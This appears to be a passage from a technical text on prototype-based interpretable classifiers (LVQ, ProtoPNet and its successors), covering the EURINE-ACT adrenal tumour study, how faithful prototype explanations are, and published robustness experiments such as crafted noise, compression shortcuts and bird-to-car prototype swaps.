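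Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) report the EURINE-ACT study in *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*. They trained a matrix LVQ classifier on 139 earlier patients, 40 with carcinoma and 99 with adenoma. Its inputs were the amounts of 15 steroids in urine collected over 24 hours, and it calculated a risk score from the distances to the carcinoma and adenoma prototypes. They then tested it on 2,017 new patients from 14 hospitals in 11 countries. The hospitals did not see the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment or the final diagnosis.

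| Risk according to the score | Carcinoma | Other tumours | Share with carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 83 | 157 | 34.6% |
| Moderate | 13 | 655 | 1.9% |
| Low | 2 | 1,107 | 0.2% |

A randomly chosen carcinoma patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without carcinoma about 95% of the time. A high score was also a better sign of carcinoma than a tumour at least 4 cm across, since only 19.7% of patients with tumours that large had carcinoma. Among the 106 patients with a large tumour, a suspicious scan and a high score, 76.4% had carcinoma.

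Bancos and colleagues set the high-risk threshold so that more than 65% of patients above it would have carcinoma, but only 34.6% did. This may be because carcinoma was less common in the test group (4.9% of patients) than in the training group (29%). A score based on distances to two prototypes needs calibration before anyone can read it as a probability.

The study also included 65 patients with other malignant tumours, of whom only seven had high scores and 30 had low ones. The classifier compared each patient only with carcinoma and adenoma, so a patient with a third kind of tumour could easily be closer to the adenoma prototype. "More like an adenoma than a carcinoma" can therefore be a faithful explanation of a low score even when the tumour is malignant.

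EURINE-ACT tested the score and not the explanation. Nobody measured whether doctors understood the prototypes or made better decisions after seeing them.

### Do the relevances show what matters?

Some outside evidence suggests that the steroids hold a recognisable signal. The review *Future Directions in Diagnosis, Prognosis and Disease Monitoring of Adrenocortical Carcinoma* reports that three of 32 steroids were the most informative in a 2011 forerunner with 45 carcinomas and 102 adenomas. One was THS, a breakdown product of a substance the body normally turns into cortisol. The finding makes biological sense. Another review, *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?*, explains that carcinomas may lose the ability to finish making steroids, so the unfinished ingredients build up. A separate team, Kerkhofs and colleagues, found in 2015 that a cut-off on THS alone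 identified all 27 carcinomas in its sample and gave almost no false alarms.

Without such evidence, a relevance matrix is a weaker guide. *The Coming of Age of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial, lists LVQ as interpretable by design. It also defines faithfulness as whether relevance scores indicate true importance. For LVQ, that depends on whether "importance" means importance to the trained model or to the problem it was trained on.

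Suppose two steroids rise and fall together exactly in all the training patients and have a combined relevance of 0.6. Training could assign all of that relevance to the first steroid, all to the second, or some to each. Every distance between a training patient and a prototype would stay the same, as long as the two steroids follow the same pattern in the prototypes. But a reader would draw different conclusions from the three relevance matrices about which steroid matters.

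The two matrices would also give different distances for some new patients. If a patient matches a prototype on the first steroid but differs from it by 2 units on the second, these two steroids add nothing to the squared distance under the first matrix and 2.4 under the second. We cannot tell from the training data which matrix is right.

Strickert, Hammer and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization and improved interpretation of linear data mappings and adaptive distance measures*, show that this is a general problem with learned linear transformations such as Ω, particularly when there are many measurements. If there are more measurements than training examples, the examples always fail to vary in some directions, so the data do not fully determine the matrix. They recommend regularizing the matrix before interpreting it, by adding a term to training that favours some solutions over others.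 It would be more cautious to report relevance as a range. In the steroid example, the range would be 0 to 0.6 for each of the two.

Training can also make the matrix too simple. Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010), in *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, found that training tends to remove too many directions from the distance, and used a different regularization term to counter this. A measurement with a relevance close to zero may therefore still be informative, even though the trained classifier ignores it.

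### Prototypes that are not typical

The decision rule doesn't require a prototype to be a typical member of its class, although the word suggests it. On a line, prototypes at 4 and 6 place the boundary at 5, and so do prototypes at −100 and 110. Both pairs classify every input identically, even if all the data lie between 0 and 10, far from the second pair.

The squared distance ‖*x* − *w*‖² equals ‖*x*‖² − 2*w*·*x* + ‖*w*‖², and the first term is the same for every prototype. The nearest prototype is therefore the one with the highest value of *w*·*x* − ‖*w*‖²/2. This is a dot product plus a constant, which is what a direction unit computes before its nonlinear function. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues use this relation to build LVQ into ordinary neural networks. Because of the same relation, LVQ can classify by direction alone, with prototypes that resemble nothing in the data.

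There is a trade-off between generative prototypes, which lie among the examples of their class, and discriminative ones, which may lie outside them but give a better boundary. An additional training term can keep prototypes typical, and some variants allow only training examples as prototypes. If a prototype is atypical, the usual caption, "this is a typical case of the class", is wrong, but the explanation is still faithful because the input really is closest to that prototype.

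This is hard to detect from accuracy. Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl, in *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities*, trained matrix LVQ to separate handwritten zeros and ones from twos and threes. An encoder network first compressed each image to 10 numbers, and a decoder network turned the prototypes back into images. With one prototype per class, each decoded image looked like two overlaid digits. With two per class, each showed a single digit, although the training labels did not distinguish between the digits in a class. Accuracy rose only from 91.5% to 92.9%, and in a similar test with other digits it did not rise at all.

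Showing users the nearest real example can also mislead them. In *Sparse approximations for kernel learning vector quantization*, Hofmann and Hammer studied a version of LVQ for data that come only as similarities between pairs of cases. Its prototypes are mixtures of many training examples, so nobody can inspect them directly. Hofmann and Hammer replaced each prototype with the closest training example and measured the resulting classifier's error rate.

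Replacing each prototype with the closest real example barely changed the error rate for 945 face scans, from 3.8% to 3.7%. For 241 members of patrol units, compared through their answers about one another, the error rate rose from 17.5% to 54.3%. Presenting the closest member as "the prototype" would have shown users a very different classifier. Substituting the example for the vector and seeing whether the decisions change is a useful check for any system that illustrates a stored vector with a real example.

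### From pixels to learned features

Pixel distance is a poor measure of likeness between images, which is a problem for LVQ as it is for Sapkota's stored pictures. Suppose an image shows a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long, on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the side turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white, for a squared distance of 40. Erasing it changes only the 20 white pixels, for a squared distance of 20. The blank image is therefore closer to the original than the shifted copy is. An LVQ explanation based on this distance would be faithful, but hard to accept as an account of resemblance.

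Centred digits on plain backgrounds hide the problem fairly well, and Voráček and Hein's classifier reached 97.3% accuracy on them. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, an LVQ model that used pixel distance was right only 48.6% of the time. Voráček and Hein's classifier reached 80.3% using the distance between internal features of an existing image-recognition network, which matches human judgements of similarity better. The two classifiers also differed in training, so the distance may not account for the whole gap.

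Size is another obstacle. A prototype for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so one prototype per class needs about 150 million numbers. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues compare this with ResNet50, which has 26 million parameters. One prototype would also be far too few for a class like dogs, which may be photographed from the front, from the side or asleep. A full relevance matrix for such photographs would have about 23 billion entries.

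These prototypes would take up almost six times as much space as ResNet50. Computers can easily store 150 million numbers, so the count alone wouldn't rule the method out, but the method would still rely on a distance that registers a small shift as a large change.

Researchers therefore moved the prototypes into the feature space of a deep network. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues replaced the final layers of a ResNet50 with LVQ and trained the encoder and prototypes together. The system reached 67.4% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with 25% fewer parameters than the original network.

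The network still chooses the nearest prototype, but the distances now depend on the encoder. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues argue that such a network is partially interpretable at best, because nobody can tell why two inputs are close together. The certificate also loses some of its meaning. Voráček and Hein's CIFAR10 classifier has guarantees for distances between features, but an attack with a pixel change of size 0.5 cut its accuracy to 5%. A change of that size can alter every colour value by less than 1% of its range.

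Turning stored vectors back into pictures can introduce further errors. Veen and colleagues decoded the most important direction in the relevance matrix and compared the result with the difference between the two decoded prototypes. Both images should show roughly what separates the classes. Their similarity, where 1 means the same pattern, was 0.965 for zeros and ones but only 0.539 for fours and fives, so a user would get different answers from the two pictures about how the classifier tells a four from a five.

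## Prototypes in a learned feature space: how ProtoPNet works

A prototype in feature space is a list of numbers, so designers need a way to show users what it represents. Some train a second network to turn feature vectors back into images, as Veen and colleagues did with LVQ. In ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network, training instead sets each prototype equal to a feature vector from a real photograph, and users see part of that photograph.

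### An autoencoder with prototypes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built prototypes into an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses each input and a decoder that is trained to rebuild it from the compressed version. For handwritten digits, the encoder reduces the 784 pixel values to a vector of 40 numbers. The network computes the squared distance from this vector to each of 15 prototypes, and an output layer turns the distances into scores for the ten digits. Because the prototypes lie in the same space as the encoded images, the decoder can turn them into pictures too.

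Training minimises

E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

where the λs set how much each of the last three terms counts.

| Term | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| E | The average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class | Accurate classification |
| R | The average squared difference between an image and its reconstruction | Accurate pictures from the decoder |
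| R₁ | The squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, averaged over the prototypes | Prototypes that decode into realistic images |
| R₂ | The squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype, averaged over the images | Prototypes that cover all the data |

R₁ and R₂ look similar, but each penalizes a fault that the other does not. If all 15 prototypes match the same "7", R₁ is zero but R₂ is large, because most images have no prototype nearby. If 14 prototypes cover the data well and the last one is far from every image, R₂ is small and only R₁ penalizes that last prototype.

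Li and colleagues tested both terms on computer-generated pictures of cars, where the task was to name the viewing angle. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without R₂, some prototypes were nearly identical and left part of the data unrepresented. With both terms, the prototypes looked like cars seen from different angles, all in the same average colour. Colour doesn't help identify the viewing angle, so the network had learned to ignore it.

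The output layer receives distances, not similarities, so the weight from a prototype to its own digit is usually large and negative. For the prototype that decodes into a 0, the weight is −25.66, so the score for 0 falls by 25.66 for every unit of squared distance. An image of a 6 gets the right label largely because it is far from the prototypes of other digits, which lowers those digits' scores, so "this looks like that 6" is only part of the reason for the label.

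A decoded picture can also suggest the wrong role for a prototype. One prototype decodes into a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for 2, −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8, so distance from this prototype lowers the scores for 7 and 8 more than the score for 2.

Li and colleagues call their explanations loyal to what the network computes. That is true of the distances and weights, but the pictures also depend on the decoder. The decoder reconstructed the training digits well, with a typical error per pixel of about 7% of the range from black to white. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. Their own network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder.

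### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet stands for "prototypical part network", a name that reflects how each prototype represents part of an image. Chen and colleagues developed it on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that later became the standard test for such networks. CUB includes a box around each bird and marks the centres of body parts such as eyes and wings. Chen and colleagues used the boxes to crop the photographs but trained the network only on species labels, so no training label identified a head or a wing.

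The encoder is a standard image-recognition network with two small layers added at the end. It turns a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of positions, each with a feature vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. If the photograph is divided evenly, each position corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square. A prototype is a vector of the same length as these feature vectors. Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

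For every prototype and every position, the network computes the score

log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε))

where *d* is the squared distance between the two vectors and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when *d* is zero. With ε = 0.0001, for example, the scores are as follows.

| Distance | *d* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.32 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
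| 3.2 | 10 | 0.10 |

The score is highest at the prototype and fades to zero far away, so this is a local unit. Its peak is much sharper than a Gaussian's. Between distances of 0 and 0.1 the score halves, while exp(−*d*) would fall by only 1%. Small differences between two very close matches can therefore affect the decision more than the difference between a fair match and none at all. The highest possible score is log(1/ε), so a smaller ε makes the peak higher.

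The 49 scores for one prototype form its similarity map. The network keeps only the highest score, so a prototype can match anywhere in the photograph, and a second match elsewhere adds nothing. The output layer then combines the 2,000 remaining scores into species totals, as in the penguin example, without adding any constants.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototype from the head of that species and 4.392 against one from the wing. If ε is 0.0001, the distances are about 0.04 and 0.11. With output weights of 1, the two matches add 10.9 to the total for the red-bellied woodpecker.

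To make the picture of a prototype, software computes the similarity map for the training photograph that the prototype came from and enlarges the map to the photograph's size. It then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. The user sees the patch inside this rectangle beside the new photograph, which has its own box around the area that matched best.

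The top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, or nearly two and a half of the 32-by-32 squares, so the rectangle always covers at least that much. If the highest values lie in two separate places, the rectangle also covers everything between them. Every map has a top 5%, however weak its scores are, so the rectangle alone is no evidence of a good match, and users need the score as well.

### Training and projection

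Training has three stages. The first trains the encoder and the prototypes together while the output weights stay fixed at 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other species. The objective adds two terms to the classification error. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any position in an image's grid and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over the training images. The separation cost is the same average computed with the prototypes of all other species, multiplied by −1.

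Suppose an image's smallest squared distance is 0.2 to the prototypes of the correct species and 0.5 to those of the other species. The image then adds 0.2 to the cluster cost and −0.5 to the separation cost. Increasing the second distance to 0.9 would improve the separation cost by lowering the image's contribution to −0.9. Generalized LVQ compares the same two distances, *d*⁺ and *d*⁻, but measures them for the whole input, whereas ProtoPNet measures them at the best-matching position in the image.

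The costs and the negative weights penalise a prototype for matching photographs of other species. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes prototypes represent features characteristic of one species. But training on species labels favours any feature that separates the species, and a background can do that as well as a beak can. Chen and colleagues found that prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several species usually show background, and an automatic filter can remove these prototypes. The filter would miss prototypes that show a background found with only one species.

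The cluster cost resembles Li and colleagues' R₂, because it requires every image to have a suitable prototype nearby. ProtoPNet has no equivalent of R₁, so no term directly requires every prototype to lie near a training patch. Instead, the second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from the training images of the same species. A species with 30 training photographs has 30 × 49 = 1,470 candidates.

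The third stage adjusts only the output weights. A penalty on the weights between prototypes and other species pushes those weights from −0.5 towards zero, so that fewer decisions depend on what a bird does not resemble. The encoder and prototypes stay fixed, so each prototype still equals the feature vector of its training patch. Designers can repeat the cycle, but returning to the first stage moves the prototypes away from their patches until the next projection.

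### When projection leaves predictions unchanged

Projection moves vectors that training has carefully placed, so it can change the network's decisions. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem about when a correct prediction survives. For each prototype, let *r* be the distance before projection between the prototype and the nearest position in the image. The theorem assumes that, for some number δ between 0 and 1:

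- The nearest position to each prototype is the same after projection.
- Each prototype of the correct species moves by at most (√(1+δ) − 1)*r*, and its *r* is at most √(1−δ).
- Each prototype of another species moves by at most θ*r* − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every species has the same number *m* of prototypes, with output weights of 1 to their own species and 0 to all others.

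Projection then lowers the score of the correct species by at most

Δ = *m* log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and raises any other score by at most the same amount. If the two highest scores were at least 2Δ apart, the prediction cannot change.

With δ = 0.5 and ten prototypes per species, a prototype of the correct species may move by up to 22% of its distance *r* from the image, and one of another species by slightly less than 18%. The limit is proportional to *r*, so it is strictest for the closest matches, which also contribute the highest scores. Δ is 10 × log 2.25 = 8.1, so the gap must be at least 16.2.

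The required gap is above 13.9 for every δ, because (1+δ)(2−δ) is always greater than 2. A gap of 13.9 between two scores means the network gives one species about a million times the probability of the other. The theorem therefore covers only predictions more lopsided than this, although Chen and colleagues describe it as applying to predictions made with "some confidence". The last assumption also doesn't hold exactly in practice, because the weights to other species are −0.5 at the first projection and only close to zero later.

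The theorem explains why small moves do little harm, but how far the prototypes move and what happens to the decisions must still be measured. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) did this for a related design, ProtoTree, in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*. On CUB, the average distance between a trained prototype and the nearest training patch was 0.0020, and accuracy was 82.2% both before and after projection. Hofmann and Hammer applied the same check to LVQ.

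Projection can reduce accuracy. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) report that another network, ProtoPFormer, omits projection for this reason. They suspect that its prototypes were too far from any training patch.

### What the explanation claims

According to *This looks like what?*, researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its output layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two properties. The third combines several claims, and projection guarantees only one of them.

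| Claim behind "this looks like that" | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The feature vector at this position is at distance *d* from the prototype, after squaring | The network's own calculation |
| The match added this many points to the species' total | The network's own calculation |
| The prototype is the feature vector at one position of this training photograph, which shows the same species | Projection |
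| The boxes contain the pixels that produced the two feature vectors | Only experiments |
| The two patches look alike to a person | Only experiments |
| The prototype represents one recognisable part, typical of the species | Only experiments |

Projection ties the "that" in "this looks like that" to a specific training patch. Without projection, a designer can still display the nearest training patch, but Ma and colleagues point out that this patch may be arbitrarily far from the vector the network uses.

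The equality is between vectors, but the user sees pixels. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, argue that the vectors in ProtoPNet and its successors draw on the entire image, not just the regions inside the boxes. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that JPEG compression can sharply lower the similarity score between patches that look the same to people.

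Projection also does not make a prototype typical, because it picks the training vector closest to where training left the prototype. A user cannot tell from a single patch whether its colour, shape or texture mattered. Chen and colleagues infer from a high score that the photograph contains a patch with a concept similar to the prototype's. They support this with examples, including a prototype whose nearest patches are all heads of black-footed albatrosses. The inference holds only if the encoder places patches of the same concept close together and other patches farther away.

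### What later designs changed

Two designs need far fewer prototypes because they share them between species. In ProtoTree, an image passes through a decision tree with a prototype at each fork. It takes the "present" branch with probability exp(−distance), where the distance is not squared. The tree has about 200 prototypes for CUB and needs only one projection, after training. Nauta and colleagues found that one fork separated grey catbirds from black terns by a green leaf in the background. Such a prototype, like the strip of blue in the mushroom example, can expose a fault in the model.

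*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces the second design, ProtoPool. Each species uses up to ten prototypes from a shared pool of 202, and training gradually determines which ones. ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average score over the image from its highest score, to favour features that occur in only one place. In one example, the highest score is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, so the result is 5.58. Every position in the image now affects the result, so a box around the best match no longer accounts for the whole score.

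Other designs replaced the distance. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced TesNet, which scores a match by the dot product of a patch's feature vector and a prototype of length 1. Training also pushes each species' prototypes towards right angles to one another, so that they capture different features. Wang and colleagues object that distance-based prototypes implicitly assume Gaussian clusters, and that this assumption does not suit complex data.

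A dot product has no maximum, so TesNet's prototypes are direction units. This also affects projection, because TesNet selects the training patch with the largest dot product. For a prototype at (1, 0), a patch at (1, 0) scores 1 and a patch at (3, 3) scores 3, so TesNet selects the second even though the first is identical to the prototype.

Cosine similarity avoids this problem by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The identical patch then scores 1 and the other 0.71. But (10, 0) also scores 1, so a perfect score means only that two vectors point the same way. ProtoViT, designed by Ma and colleagues, uses this measure with a vision transformer, an encoder that cuts the image into patches and combines information across them. Each prototype consists of several smaller vectors that match neighbouring patches, so it can adapt to a bird's pose. ProtoViT keeps projection.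 Before comparing vectors, it subtracts a summary of the whole image from each patch's vector, so each match depends explicitly on the whole image as well as the patch.

The move away from distance has continued. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues, found that cosine similarity improved accuracy in five designs, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. However, the paper's appendix (2026) attributes most of ProtoPNet's gain to rescaling the vectors to length 1. For such vectors, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank matches in the same order. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring length, which a distance-based network can also do.

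*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) drops stored prototype vectors. Instead, each component of the encoder's feature vectors serves as a prototype, and the components at each image position are scaled to sum to 1. The network takes each component's highest value across the image, then adds these values using non-negative weights.

Suppose pictures belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog, and to another if they contain neither. A network trained on class labels alone, such as ProtoPNet, could learn a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs. To address this, PIP-Net also trains its encoder to assign the same prototype to corresponding patches in two altered copies of the same image.

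Because the model stores no prototype vectors, it has no projection step. Users see the ten training patches that activate a prototype most strongly, much as participants in Colin and colleagues' study saw images that activated an ordinary neuron. "This looks like that" now means that a patch activates the same unit as the displayed patches, and users have to work out from those examples what the unit detects.

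## When the network's similarity differs from what people see

ProtoPNet compares two feature vectors, but a user reads "this looks like that" as a statement about two patches of photograph. The encoder may give similar vectors to patches that look nothing alike, or very different vectors to patches that no viewer could tell apart. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that people can understand ProtoPNet's explanations only if two patches are close in feature space exactly when they look similar to a person. They tried to produce both kinds of mismatch in ProtoPNets trained on CUB with three standard encoders (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19).

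### A head on a stomach

In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues started with a correctly classified photograph in which the network matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head prototype to the bird's head. They then searched for a small change to the photograph that would lower the prototype's score there and raise it somewhere clearly wrong, such as the stomach. They allowed changes only in the patches relevant to the scores and limited the change in each colour value to 8/255, about 3% of its range. In each of 40 steps, they calculated whether raising or lowering each value would help, moved it by 2/255 in that direction, and trimmed any change that went over the limit.

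The original and altered photographs look the same to a person, but the box showing the match moves. In one example, the head prototype matches the stomach with a higher score than it had on the head. Hoffmann and colleagues limited the experiment to altered photographs in which the network still names the right species.

ProtoPNet's design helps explain how the predicted species can stay the same. The output layer receives the highest score on each similarity map but not its position. Suppose a head prototype scores 4.5 on the head and 0.5 on the stomach, and the altered photograph reverses the two scores. The output layer receives 4.5 for both photographs, so this prototype adds the same amount to the species' total score.

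The new box still reports the comparison correctly, because the feature vector at the stomach is now close to the prototype and the network uses that score. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation has become implausible but is still faithful. A high score does not guarantee a visible resemblance.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the attack on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying to move each photograph's five best-matching prototypes to a different patch. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. This count is generous, since one moved prototype is enough and the new patch need not be absurd. Someone with access to the network also has to design the change, so it is unlikely to happen by accident.

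### Compression that the explanation never mentions

JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, which leaves artefacts that people barely notice. In their other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 CUB species at random and compressed all photographs of those species to 20% quality before training. They then took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly, noted the best-matching prototype for each, and gave the network the uncompressed versions.

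The prototype's score dropped sharply in the examples. The scores did not all shrink by the same proportion, and the top few prototypes for the compressed version generally did not keep their ranks. A fall in the score can exaggerate the change in feature space because ProtoPNet's score has a sharp peak. But the accuracies show that compression also affected the decision.

| Encoder | Ordinary training, original test photographs | Half the species compressed in training and testing | Half compressed in training, original test photographs |
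|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

When compression was present in both training and testing, the networks did 3 to 5 points better than ordinary ProtoPNets, most likely because the artefacts narrow the choice from 200 species to 100. Without compression at test time, accuracy fell below 50%. That is not much higher than the 40% or so a network would get by assigning every clean photograph to one of the 100 species whose training photographs were uncompressed. Such a network would be right about four-fifths of the time on those species and always wrong on the rest.

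The networks relied on compression, but their explanations showed matching bird parts with high scores and did not reveal this. A box could hardly have revealed it, because a box marks a place and compression affects the whole photograph. By contrast, a faithful explanation could outline the blue tray in the mushroom example.

This is a more practical worry than the head on the stomach because it needs no attacker. Training images often come from several sources. If one hospital stores its scans in compressed form and also treats more cancer patients than the others, a prototype network could learn to associate compression with cancer, yet its diagnosis would be explained with two matching patches of tissue. Hoffmann and colleagues expect such faults to be harder to notice in medical images than in photographs of birds. In their experiment, though, even the bird explanations looked sensible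 as long as the test photographs were compressed.

### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes rather than the photographs. They trained ProtoViT, Ma and colleagues' vision transformer design, on CUB, then ran photographs of cars through its encoder. They replaced each bird prototype with the vectors of the car patches that best matched it. They then fine-tuned the model, since retraining the output layer can correct some of the errors the swap introduces.

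They compared this matching method with a simpler one, which assigns the car photographs to bird species at random and uses ordinary projection to select among them. They also tried both methods with 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species not in CUB. These are the accuracies on CUB, averaged over five runs.

| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Unseen birds, projection | Unseen birds, matching | Cars, projection | Cars, matching |
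|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

With matching, the best encoder lost 1.5 points after the switch to cars, and the smallest lost 6.7. On average, car prototypes did less than one point worse than prototypes from unseen birds. But the explanations are bizarre. In one, the main reason for the label "least auklet" is that the bird's eye is similar to a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. In others, blue parts of lazuli buntings match blue parts of cars.

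Projection guarantees that each prototype is the feature vector of a real patch, but this experiment shows that it guarantees little about what the patch contains. If a car door has nearly the same vector as a bird's wing, storing one instead of the other hardly changes the scores. The conditions of Chen and colleagues' theorem likewise concern how far the vectors move, not what the new patches show. Accuracy that stays the same after projection, as it did for ProtoTree, is therefore no evidence that the patches are meaningful.

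Closeness is probably only part of the explanation. When Baniecki and Biecek assigned car photographs to species at random, accuracy was still between 69% and 77%, while guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%. ProtoViT compares each photograph with about 2,000 prototypes. The output layer may be able to use the scores as coordinates, much as the distances to enough RBF centres determine a point's position. Many different sets of reference vectors could provide such coordinates.

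García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, found something similar with handwritten digits. They extended Li and colleagues' autoencoder design and, in one test, used fixed random vectors as prototypes while the rest of the network trained. Accuracy was comparable to that with learned prototypes, and the decoder still turned the random vectors into sharp pictures of digits. The encoder and decoder had adapted to the prototypes. In another test, a prototype decoded into a clear 0 and its 12 nearest test images were all zeros, but its output weights favoured the class "any other digit".

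The car experiment doesn't prove that the original bird prototypes were misleading. A blue wing and a blue door may have similar vectors because the encoder responds to blue. If so, either picture is an example of what the network detects. But a user who saw only the wing would probably conclude that the network had detected a wing. The car makes it easier to see that the shared feature might be colour, although Baniecki and Biecek warn that such readings are guesses.

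The swap also required full access to the model, and most users would question a prototype that was obviously a car. Baniecki and Biecek point out that small patches can make the swap harder to notice. Patches from unseen birds would make it harder still. In separate experiments, they showed that someone who controls a prototype network's training can make its explanations hide what drives a decision.

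### Is this a problem with prototypes?

Ordinary deep networks are also sensitive to crafted noise and compression, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. When they attacked their ProtoPNets' species predictions instead of the matches, with the same limit of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0%. This weakness comes largely from the encoder, and adding prototypes does not remove it. Attackers can also manipulate the heatmaps used to explain ordinary networks, so unstable explanations are not unique to prototypes.

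The certificates for LVQ, however, depend on small changes to the input having only small effects on the distances. This is guaranteed when LVQ works directly on the input, but not for changes to the pixels when an encoder comes first.

Noise can change the reason ProtoPNet gives while leaving the label correct, so a team that monitors only accuracy won't notice. An ordinary classifier gives no reason, so noise can do visible harm only by changing its label or confidence. Swapping birds for cars is also possible only in a network that stores cases. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks offer no stronger guarantee of correctness than black boxes do, and may create a false sense of security. Their experiments support this conclusion for the pictures, but a user can still check the arithmetic that connects the similarity scores to the class.

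Hoffmann and colleagues' equivalence is too strict in one respect. A network that separates two species by a detail of plumage most people overlook would give different scores to patches that look the same to a person. This breaks the equivalence but makes the network more useful. A more reasonable requirement would be that a match not depend on differences irrelevant to the class. The changes in matching caused by compression and crafted noise violate this weaker requirement too.

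### Training the network to ignore small changes

Adversarial training is the usual defence against crafted noise. During training, an algorithm alters each image to increase the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fast version of this method with changes of up to 8/255.

| Encoder and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Photographs in which a match could be moved |
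|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The attack on the matches now succeeded about a third as often, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by about 20 percentage points, roughly doubling the number of errors. Few users would accept that loss when an attacker can still change the explanation in a quarter to a third of photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained for only ten passes through the data, so a more thorough attempt might do better.

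Dealing with compression reduced accuracy much less. They gave every training image a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species, so that compression artefacts no longer helped to identify the species. Accuracy on the original test photographs was then between 76.3% and 77.7%, at most 2 points below ordinary training. When half the species in the test set were compressed, accuracy was between 74.6% and 76.6%. The networks had scored 5 to 6 points higher when compression narrowed the choice to half the species, but that clue would not exist in normal use. The similarity scores also became much less erratic, though not completely stable.

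This remedy, known as data augmentation, works best when designers know which differences to include. A team unaware that one hospital compresses its scans may not think to vary compression. Each kind of change may also need its own treatment. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) describes a test in which cropping or rotating a photograph led ProtoPNet to detect different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree's prototypes stayed the same. In another test, large changes to brightness, colour and perspective reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy only slightly. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are stable.

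### Pretraining on paired views

PIP-Net is trained to make its prototypes resistant to such changes. Before it sees any class labels, it trains on two altered versions of each image. *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) describes how an algorithm first shears, rotates or shifts the image, then makes two copies and randomly changes properties such as the brightness, sharpness, hue or contrast of each. The algorithm crops each copy only slightly, keeping at least 95%, so that a given position shows roughly the same part of the scene in both.

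The alignment loss, which is lowest when the network assigns corresponding patches to the same prototype, is

−log(*z*′·*z*″)

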